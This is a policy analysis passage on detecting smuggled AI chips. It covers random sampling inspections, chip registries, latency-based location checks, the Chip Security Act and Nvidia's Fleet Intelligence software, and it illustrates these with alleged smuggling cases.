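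The inspector should also choose the sample from the seller's records, because a sample of the boxes in the room cannot reveal that a box is missing. For example, if 20,000 of the roughly 136,000 chips Megaspeed imported were missing, an inspector who asked to see 19 chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 50 were missing, the same chance would require about 8,000 checks.

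A monitor could find a large diversion by checking a small sample of chips, but would need to check many more to find a small one. The monitor would still have to find out why a chip was missing, since it might be broken or at another site.

The amount of notice given before an inspection also matters. Sun and a broker allegedly relabelled Company-1's dummy servers the day before a visit. An unannounced visit would have prevented that, though it would not have brought back the real servers. Under the stricter agreements that many states have accepted, international nuclear inspectors can demand access to some sites at 24 hours' notice or less.

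### Chip registries

A registry would give inspectors the list of chips they need to sample from. It would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report when they sell or move chips. The original version of the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would have let the Commerce Department keep a record of exported chips, including their locations and current end users.

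In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty. It would require states to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. A single server with eight B200s would exceed that limit, by the processing measure in the US export rules.

A registry would have been most useful in the Earthmade case. The smugglers would presumably not have registered the sale to China, so the registry would still have listed 27 servers in Kuala Lumpur. But it would also have listed an owner who had to produce them on request. Without a registry, that owner could have replied that he had sold the servers and didn't know where they were.

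In the Houston and Tampa cases, the registry would have had to cover sales within the United States, where Hsu and, allegedly, Janford bought their chips. A registry that began at the border would have recorded the chips only after the lie to the seller, and probably after someone had disguised them. A registry of domestic sales would have shown hundreds of data centre GPUs at Hsu's vacant office suites.

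A registry alone would not detect a plausible false location. Company-1 could have registered its servers at the warehouse and shown inspectors the dummies, and the Keelung group could have registered theirs at Chief Telecom. Inspectors would still have to visit and properly test the servers, or obtain evidence of location from the chips themselves.

### Location checks

A monitor can check a chip's approximate location without a satellite receiver. A computer at a known location sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives in 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres. If the computer were in Kuala Lumpur and the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the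 chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's key.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that this method has worked on Nvidia H100s. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, also cites working H100 prototypes and quotes Nvidia as saying that software for location checks is "technically feasible to develop". The limit on signal speed is a sound basis for the method, but a demonstration on willing owners' chips doesn't show how well it would work against someone trying to defeat it.

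The obvious way to avoid the check is to keep the chip offline, which many data centres also do for security. A failure to report would therefore justify a visit but would not prove smuggling. Company-1's servers would not have reported at all after delivery, supposedly because they were in storage. A rule that every chip must report within, say, 90 days of delivery would have brought inspectors to the warehouse sooner.

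| Gap in the alleged schemes | Registry | Location check | Surprise visit with a working test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers resold after a real delivery (Earthmade) | Names an owner who must produce them | Servers go silent or reply from too far away | Finds them missing |
| Sale to an American straw buyer (Houston) | Helps if it covers US sales | Helps if it covers chips sold in the US | Finds a vacant office |
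| Dummy servers (Company-1) | Little help alone | No replies from the warehouse | Exposes the dummies |
| Insider who vouches for a false site (Keelung) | Little help alone | No replies from the declared site | Finds a site without enough power |

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require location checks. Its sponsors include Republican Senator Tom Cotton, Republican Representative Bill Huizenga and Democratic Representative Bill Foster. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on March 26, 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

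Under that version, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the law's passage, and the Commerce Department would decide which kinds were acceptable. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic on-site audits or inventories could be enough. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise people can move chips before the auditors arrive.

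The Supermicro case strongly supports Rehman's point. An inventory every August could have satisfied this version of the bill, and prosecutors say Company-1 used deception to pass just such an inventory. The requirement also covers only chips that are exported or move within a foreign country, so, read literally, it would not have applied to Hsu's GPUs while he was still buying them in North Carolina.

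Congress seems close to passing some form of the bill. In July 2026, the Senate was preparing to add it to the annual defence bill with two other chip measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last needed, agreed to attach three chip-export bills, presumably the same three. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, so it may differ from the committee's version.

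On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It estimates location from signal delays and from data that the servers send about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

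The Fleet Intelligence software would have been most relevant to Megaspeed, which rents out computing power and whose chips Nvidia could not fully account for. It would have done less about ALX, Earthmade, Janford and Hao Global, which were American resellers whose stated customers might not have counted as neoclouds. The software also covers only a little over 100,000 GPUs so far, probably fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. An international monitor would have to ask for the results from Nvidia, which has offered them for audits by BIS.

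### Secrecy, sovereignty and cost

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into systems that use the chips. The CAIS Action Fund replies that a simple ping protects privacy and doesn't enable government surveillance. Both could be right about different designs. A signed reply to a ping reveals little besides the chip's identity and its maximum possible distance from the sender. Software that also reports temperature and power use could reveal how heavily a customer is using its chips, and it gives attackers more code to exploit.

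A monitor that relied on American software would also have trouble winning China's trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. An international body would probably need a small, open program that each side's engineers could check. Such a review would be easier with Fleet Intelligence, which is open source according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

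Sellers may also object to giving a foreign inspector their customer lists. They could hand over an encrypted list that they can't alter later, and reveal only the entries the inspector picks at random. Site visits can also limit what the inspector learns. Chemical weapons inspectors already let hosts cover sensitive equipment, and a GPU can sign a random number without revealing what it has been used for.

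Sovereignty is the harder problem. Singapore's police could not search in Malaysia, and Russia could end the UN panel with one vote. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the Chip Security Act avoided mandatory "kill switches" and postponed more intrusive measures until after a study. But Foster plans a stricter bill under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Other governments would reasonably worry about relying on chips that Washington could disable.

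States could avoid the panel's fate by giving a monitor a permanent mandate, so that only a decision could end it. They could also require buyers to agree to inspections as a condition of sale, before the chips ship. A buyer who then refused an inspection would lose future supplies, which is a serious threat to a cloud company but much less so to a front company that plans only a few orders.

Neither arrangement would get inspectors into a Chinese data centre unless China agreed. Beijing has denounced the three US chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It would have little reason to help enforce export rules aimed at it, but it might agree to a treaty that also limited American computing power. Even if a treaty allows inspections, members may not request them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention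 can demand a surprise inspection of any other member, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

The industry's main objections are feasibility and cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could "of course" do it, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes Foster's account more believable.

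Honest buyers would bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server seller with a Malaysian hub, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was also willing to use Nvidia's software if it helped his customers get approval. The CAIS Action Fund similarly argues that governments could approve more sales if they could check where the chips went.

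Sampling would be fairly cheap, since 29 tests can reveal a 10% shortfall at a site with thousands of servers. Travelling, negotiating access and tracing missing chips would probably cost much more. The UN panel's eight experts would be far too few to inspect the world's AI data centres, so a monitor of that size would have to rely on location checks and tips to choose which sites to visit.
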